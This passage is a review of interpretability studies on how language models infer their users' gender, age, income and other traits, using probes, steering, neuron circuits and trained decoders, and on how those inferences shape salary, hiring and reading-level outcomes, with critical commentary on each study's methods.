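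A probe's output therefore mixes a default guess with the evidence in the message. The probability rose by 0.056 for "dad" and fell by 0.44 for "mum", but this difference alone doesn't show that the model is far more sensitive to motherhood. A male default could also help explain why the dashboard in the 2024 user study was less accurate for women.

The default guess of male also helps explain the emoji results. An average emoji lowers the probability of male only from 0.94 to 0.89. Emojis changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, presumably where the message started closer to the boundary or the emoji had an unusually large effect. Every change was from male to female, as expected if most messages start on the male side.

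The same word can also suggest different genders depending on the phrasing. "My husband and I" was read as male with a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for "My wife and I", yet "I have a husband" was read as female. The author found that mentioning a brother or sister tends to shift the estimate towards that person's gender. Role-played conversations lack the decoys that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used to guard against this kind of confusion.

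### The model's default or the probe's

One commenter suggested that the male default might come from the probe rather than the model. The author replied that the training conversations contained equal numbers of men and women. However, balanced training only prevents the probe from favouring one gender on conversations like those it was trained on, so it could still default to male when a message contains no clues about gender.

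The default guess of "male" could come from the training conversations. If the role-played women often mention boyfriends and skincare, while many of the men just ask plain questions, a probe could learn that a lack of feminine cues means "male". It would then label a plain question about rice as male in any language model. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone separates the groups in this kind of data, so such a rule is possible. Running its word-count classifier on the 48 neutral messages would test this. If the classifier also labelled most of them male, the training conversations would be enough to explain the default.

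Some evidence suggests that the model itself defaults to male. When asked whether the writer of a neutral message was male or female, Llama-3.2-3B answered "male" 78% of the time, while the probe chose "male" 85% of the time. But the question may have prompted the guess. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that the same model also tended to produce men when it invented people without further instructions, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 tended to produce women.

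Models can also have defaults for traits other than gender. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Kimi K2.6 often guessed that users were white, male, unmarried native English speakers aged 18 to 34, and it never guessed that anyone was 55 or over. A default can be a sensible guess about who uses chatbots, but a 0.94 probability that the user is male would be well calibrated only if about 94% of the people who send such neutral messages were men.

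Llama-3.2-3B probably has some male default, but the size of the probe's default is hard to interpret without a test like the one with word counts. The effects of the edits are more trustworthy. The author trained new probes for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and repeated all 520 comparisons. The 50 combinations of edit and trait ranked in a similar order to the original model, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. But if all the probes learned from the same role-played conversations, some of this agreement could come from the stereotypes in those conversations.

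The post also gives one example of inferred gender affecting an answer. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the model offered more reassurance about anxiety. When the author kept the emoji but steered the model towards "male", the extra reassurance disappeared.

This is a better test than steering alone, because it changes the estimate while keeping the cue. But steering raised the probability of "male" to 0.998, which is about three times the original message's logit. The example is also unusual, because this emoji moved the logit by about 4.2, nearly seven times the average.

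### When a different person starts typing

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* examined how quickly a model's estimate of its user's age changes during a conversation. Its author trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B using 600 conversations written by GPT-3.5, with "I think the age of this user is" added to each. Some probes reached 95% accuracy. The author then applied the probes from layer 20 of 28 to conversations in which one user replaces another.

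Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 96 of these conversations. In each one, the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. In half of them, a user announced the change, as when a child who had been asking about dinosaurs wrote, "My mom is taking over the computer." In the other half, the user changed without warning. For example, a child talked about a teddy bear who might be a pirate, and then the next user asked for a memo about project deadlines.

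When the change of user was announced, the probe's prediction switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. The probe detected new adolescent users immediately in every conversation, but this could be an artefact, because a mixture of childish and adult text may look adolescent. In one unannounced switch from a child to an adult, the probe still predicted "adolescent" after the adult's second message.

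As in *Reading Between the Prompts*, later text strongly influenced the estimate. This is useful when a new person has taken over the conversation, but harmful when the same person has only changed the subject, as when a parent asks for a bedtime story and then a memo.

A harder test would change the user but not the topic. The mother could announce that she has taken over and then ask the question her child would have asked. The probe's prediction should switch from "child" to "adult" if it tracks the user, and stay at "child" if it tracks the topic.

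The author also asked the model to name the user's age group. It overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age, and the author concludes that the model holds information it can't easily report. But the question listed "child" first, and the author scored each reply by the first age group it mentioned, so a reply that just repeated the options would have counted as "child". Shuffling the options would show how much this affected the result.

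In a second version, the model had to reply with a random six-character code for the user's age group. Accuracy was low again, although a model this small may struggle to match groups to codes. Steering towards the user's true age improved the results in both versions, which the post describes as unlocking latent knowledge. But the author had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so the steering may have supplied the answer instead. If steering towards a wrong age made the model give that age's code just as readily, the model would only be following the steering.

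Steering had less effect on some ordinary answers. When the author asked for tips on managing money, the advice was much the same for all four age groups, and even the version for a child recommended paying off high-interest debt.

### Salary advice in small and large models

A follow-up to *What gives you away* steered Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B to see how the user's traits affected advice. Steering towards higher SES raised the recommended salary by 141% across the three models, which would turn $60,000 into about $145,000. The models also recommended higher salaries to men and used less encouraging language when a woman asked whether to apply for a job.

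The author reports the 141% as a single figure for all three models and doesn't compare it with random directions. The direction might also represent large sums of money rather than a wealthy user, as with Chen and colleagues' apartment prices.

The author next tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. These are closed models, so the experiments could only change the text of the conversation. The models still used stereotypes in fiction. Their surgeons were usually men and their nurses women, and a character called José earned about $42,000 while one called Wei earned about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

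In a more demanding test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, a difference of under 2%. When asked afterwards to estimate their current incomes, it guessed $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second. Claude's answers followed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure but mentioned Aspen and boarding school as clues.

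Questions of taste gave different results. A cheerful message with an emoji was more likely to get recommendations for romance novels, while a blunt version of the same request got more science fiction and thrillers. The author guesses that later training has left the stereotypes in place but limited their influence on advice where using them would look like discrimination. That would fit these examples, but an emoji also suggests a light-hearted mood, which could affect the choice of book without any guess about gender.

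The gap between 141% and 2% doesn't show that larger models are fairer, because the small models' figure comes from changing their activations and the large models' from clues in a conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, which used real conversations, smaller models also recommended similar average salaries to different groups. A fair comparison would test the three small models on the conversations about Aspen and double shifts too. Gemini may also have had no estimate of income when it gave its advice, and produced one only when the author asked.

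Other studies, including Born and colleagues' test with candidates' names and pronouns, have found larger gaps in salary advice. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also found pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice when it assigned personas to models, although the personas changed the models' scores on multiple-choice questions only a little. Equal advice in a few forum examples is therefore weak evidence that salary advice in general is fair.

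### A direction for the user's expertise

Users may also get different answers depending on how competent they seem. In *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, Llama-2 conceded to wrong corrections most briefly when the author steered it towards "educated", which suggests that it gave in without rechecking the sum. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) directly studied whether a user's stated gender, race or income changes a model's estimate of their expertise or the reading level of its answers.

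They found an expertise direction e from a difference of means. One set of sentences came from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the other from novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They then scored the activation h at the last token of each user's message:

E = h·e / ‖e‖

The test questions covered 20 common occupations, with 100 questions for each. Every question ended with a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." The models were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

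To measure the reading level of an answer, Fuentes and Mueller averaged two standard formulas:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Dale–Chall = 0.1579 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

On articles rewritten for language learners at three levels, the average was 8.8 for elementary, 10.0 for intermediate and 10.7 for advanced texts.

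The expertise direction passed two checks. For nearly all occupations, E was higher when the user's job matched the question. Steering along the direction also raised the reading level of answers for apparent experts and lowered it for apparent novices.

The effects of demographic traits differed between the models, though all three gave adults higher expertise scores than children. The two larger models also gave college graduates higher scores than people without a degree. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users and considerably lower ones to White men. Stating a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

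The reading level of the answers barely changed with gender or race, but high-income users got more complex answers in most occupations. This income gap appeared only after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the biases inside a model.

But Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users simpler answers despite giving them high expertise scores, which should have led to more complex answers if the expertise estimate controlled the reading level. Something other than the expertise direction probably produces the income gap, such as an association between low income and plain language.

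The differences by race and gender may also be too small to affect an answer. Changing any word in a message moves the activation a little along almost any direction, and a large sample can make a tiny shift statistically significant. A useful control would replace "I'm a woman" with an irrelevant remark, such as "I'm a morning person". If this moved the score as far, there would be little reason to call the gender difference a hidden bias.

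### The same direction in hiring decisions

Fuentes and Mueller also used the direction in a version of Karvonen and Marks' hiring task. They gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, each with names suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The table shows the percentage of candidates each model chose to hire.

| Model | Steered towards expertise | No steering | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
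| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

The expertise direction can clearly affect hiring decisions, although pushing Gemma-2-9B towards expertise made no difference. It is less clear that the models normally use the direction when deciding whom to hire. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired.

Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender in any model. The main text claims that the internal signals did differ between groups, as they had for the occupational questions, but the appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores. In Gemma-2-9B, the four groups' average scores ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

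The closest result to a hidden difference comes from a second direction, which Fuentes and Mueller derived by comparing CVs that suited a job with CVs that didn't. Gemma-2-9B's average scores along this direction were about 16.0 for Black candidates and 15.4 for White candidates, but it hired 78.4% of each group. The hiring rates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias in behaviour. With 111 CVs per group, each of Gemma-2-9B's rates has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

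## Checks that do not rely on probes trained on demographic labels

Nearly all the probes described so far were trained on conversations that researchers had sorted by trait, so they could only classify users into the groups the researchers had chosen. If a chatbot distinguished its users mainly by how much they know about cars, a gender probe might pick up some of that distinction without anyone noticing. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 gather evidence in other ways, though each still uses labels or fixed categories at some point.

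### From lifting weights to "Male"

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B back to individual neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP. Each of the model's 32 layers has about 14,000 neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. A circuit is the small set of neurons, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of a prediction.

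In one example, a user writes about going to the gym regularly, lifting heavy weights and setting personal bests, then asks for an invented Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the gender field, and the model filled in "Male". The message doesn't state a gender, so either the model inferred it from the weightlifting or "Male" was its default.

To trace the prediction, the researchers gave each neuron a score:

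contribution = activation × slope

The slope is the change in the predicted word's score for each unit of change in the neuron's activation. The researchers calculated it in a simplified copy of the network that replaces every nonlinear step with a linear approximation for that input. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 contributes 0.6. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total.

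The paper lists the neurons whose contributions best separate male users from female and non-binary users across many messages like the gym-goer's, but it doesn't show the circuit for the gym-goer's own message. The neuron that separates them most clearly, in layer 24, contributed 5.2% on average for men and 1.0% for everyone else, and it contributed more in every male example than in any female or non-binary example. An automatically written description links this neuron to gender markers.

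This search used gender labels only after the tracing, to choose among neurons that had contributed to the predicted word. The layer-24 neuron is therefore better evidence that the model itself computes something about gender than a probe's accuracy is.

The list for non-binary users is less convincing because the paper elsewhere describes seven of the 16 neurons on it as always active and not informative about any specific task.

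Forcing the model to fill in a gender limits what the result can show. Tracing has to start from a word the model produces, so the researchers made the model state its guess. One of the neurons on the male list, in the first layer, appears to respond to the word "gender", which the researchers had put into the reply. It contributed 4.2% for men and 3.3% for others. Part of the circuit therefore concerns the task of stating a gender. If the gym-goer had asked for a snack before training, the layer-24 neuron might have stayed inactive. Tracing back from a word in an ordinary answer, such as "tuxedo" in advice about a wedding, would show whether the same neurons matter when nobody has asked about gender.

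Arora and colleagues also note that the model's inferences about its user don't appear at a fixed token position, so probes that read only the last token can miss them. This fits the earlier suspicion that Chen and colleagues' control probes missed estimates held elsewhere in the text. A neuron that adds a fixed vector already moves activations along a line. Multiplying that vector by a probe's weights would show whether the two directions agree, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

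### Decoders that answer questions about activations

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI research organisation Transluce trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They call these models decoders. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model it examines, and training adjusts a small set of added weights. The team made decoders for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

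Choi and colleagues trained their decoder to predict the model's "revealed belief", meaning the trait that its answers seem to imply, rather than the user's real or assigned trait. If the model tells someone to wear a dress to a friend's wedding, its revealed belief is that the user is female.

The training data covered 80 traits. For each one, the researchers paired an instruction that revealed the trait with a question whose answer should depend on it. For example, they paired an instruction mentioning that the user exercises a few times a month with a question about how many calories to eat per day. GPT-4.1-mini judged what each answer assumed about the user. The researchers kept a pair only if the answers favoured the intended trait, and did so more than without the instruction. They kept about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs for the 8B model and about 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70B model. The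 decoder received activations only from the question, so it couldn't read the instruction directly.

Some decoders were not trained on gender, age and four other traits. On most tests, they still identified these traits at least as well as asking the model an open question did. A gender probe can't identify a trait it wasn't trained on, so decoders go beyond fixed directions. However, the researchers chose the list of possible answers used in the tests.

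On real conversations from PRISM, the 8B decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. This suggests that users' real traits are the wrong labels for training a probe to read the model's beliefs when the model misjudges people. However, the decoder and probe differed in more than linearity, since the probe saw five tokens from a single layer and learned from different labels. The 73% would also be less impressive if the model assumed that most users were of one gender, since a decoder could then do well by always guessing that gender.

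A more basic worry is that the decoder, which is a copy of Llama, might make the inference itself. The sentence added for Chen and colleagues' reading probes is open to a similar objection.

Interventions partly address this worry. Choi and colleagues adjusted activations until the decoder changed its prediction about the user, then put them back into the model. When the decoder read only layer 15, the model's behaviour changed much less than the decoder's prediction. When it read every layer, the model's behaviour usually changed too. The two decoders were about equally accurate at reading traits, so accuracy did not predict this difference.

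The researchers also used circuit tracing to find neurons associated with users from France (14 neurons), India (26) and South Korea (8). When they strengthened the neurons for one country, the model became more likely to name that country in the user's infobox. The decoders' answers shifted too, although neither decoder had been trained on such changes. This is good evidence that the decoders respond to something the model uses, at least for nationality and when the model has to fill in a form. The researchers did not report the same test for gender.

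*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Transluce, connects decoders back to linear directions by placing a bottleneck between the activations and the decoder. At each token, the system compares the activation with 32,768 learned directions and passes on only the 16 strongest matches. It learned these directions by predicting ordinary web text, without demographic labels. After further training on user traits other than gender and age, the decoder identified gender and age about as well as one with access to the full activations.

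Directions that nobody chose for gender still carry information about it, which supports the view that chatbots encode gender linearly. But there may not be one dedicated gender direction among them. In one example, an instruction implied that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The system's automatic descriptions linked the relevant directions to the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

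### Training on the model's own guesses

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's belief about its user has no outside standard of correctness, so the training signal should come from the model itself. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on 13 traits. Five are demographic or political (gender, continent, education, income and political orientation), and the other eight include the user's mood and trust in AI.

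Training uses two copies of the same model, whose own weights never change:

1. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities to get a belief b, such as 80% male and 20% female.
2. The first copy reads the conversation without the questions. The researchers take its activation h at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers, and compress it to 128 with a matrix A, giving v = Ah.
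3. The second copy sees a question about the user but not the conversation. A second matrix, B, turns v back into a full-sized vector, which the researchers add to this copy's activation.
4. Training adjusts A and B so that the second copy's answer, b̂, comes as close as possible to b.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ b log(b / b̂)

The loss is zero when b̂ matches b, and about 0.19 (using natural logarithms) when b is 80% male and b̂ is an even split. The second copy never sees the conversation, so any information it has about this particular user must come through the 128 numbers.

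The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the model's guesses from these 128 numbers or from the full activation. They also steered the model with differences of means in each space and counted how often its multiple-choice answers changed to the target group. They scored the probes by macro F1, where chance is about 34.

| Model | Reading, 128 numbers / full activation | Answers flipped, 128 numbers / full activation / random direction |
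|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 / 70 | 78% / 21% / 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 / 72 | 51% / 38% / 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66 / 70 | 44% / 21% / 15% |

Ordinary probes on the full activation read the guesses slightly better than probes on the compressed version, so the method's advantage is in steering, not reading. That advantage comes partly from training, because the researchers trained B to change answers to this kind of question, while the ordinary difference of means had no such training. In Llama, steering one trait also flipped 37% of answers about the others. For the demographic and political traits alone, steering flipped an average of 79% of answers in Llama, 59% in Qwen and 50% in OLMo. For continent, it flipped only 18% in Qwen and 32% in OLMo.

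The paper gives a few examples in which steering changes a film recommendation or a story's protagonist. Its main numerical test on ordinary replies concerns refusals, which depended on what the chatbot inferred about the user's intent.

The most important result for earlier work concerns probes trained on stated traits, modelled on those in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They scored 98–99 on new messages that stated a trait, but only 39–43 at predicting the model's guesses about users in the corpus of conversations. A badly placed threshold can't explain the low scores, because their AUC was also low, at about 0.66. Probes trained on the model's guesses scored 70–72 on the same corpus and 58–72 on the stated traits.

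This is a serious warning about using statements to find directions for inferred traits, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also did. But the test favours the new probes, which were trained on the same kind of guesses they had to predict. The scores are also averages over all 13 traits, and more than half of the corpus is adversarial prompts rather than ordinary chats. The outputs of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did vary sensibly with names and jobs, so the failure may be milder for gender than for a trait like trust in AI.

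Holmov and colleagues also used a rotation to convert user vectors from one model to another, which earlier studies of conversion had not tried for user traits. When two models inferred different traits for a user, the converted vector carried the first model's inference into the second in 53–54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. However, they fitted the rotation to the average vectors for the same groups they later tested, and a rotation in 128 dimensions has a lot of freedom to line up about 40 averages. A harder test would be to leave gender out of the fitting and check whether it still transfers.

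The model's guesses about a trait, which serve as the training signal, vary across differently worded questions. On average, only 72–78% of the wordings produced the model's most common answer.

### Whose belief is measured

A man in the PRISM dataset asked how to earn extra money to pay off his credit card debt, and then how to stop overspending when he lacked the willpower. He is labeled "male" because he gave that answer in a survey. When a probe is trained on such labels, as in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, "male" counts as the right answer whatever the chatbot inferred.

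When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for the gender of users in PRISM, its answers were correct in only 26% of cases with an open question and 6% with multiple-choice options. The model's decoder was correct in 47% of cases, which is no better than always guessing one gender if men and women are about equally common. Holmov and colleagues' method would treat the multiple-choice answer as the belief to reproduce, even if that answer was "female" for a male user.

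When users asked Llama 3.1 for a story about themselves, it almost always wrote about a woman, whoever the user was. The main character's gender therefore mainly reflects the request rather than what the model inferred about the user, so Choi and colleagues avoided story requests. For the 8B model, they asked for an infobox and an obituary instead, and dropped the conversation if the two implied different genders. They found no suitable questions for the 70B model, or for traits other than gender.

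The advice about his debt might not depend on any of these. The chatbot might give the same budget to anyone who mentions a credit card and a lack of willpower, even if it calls him "she" in its story and his survey response is "male".
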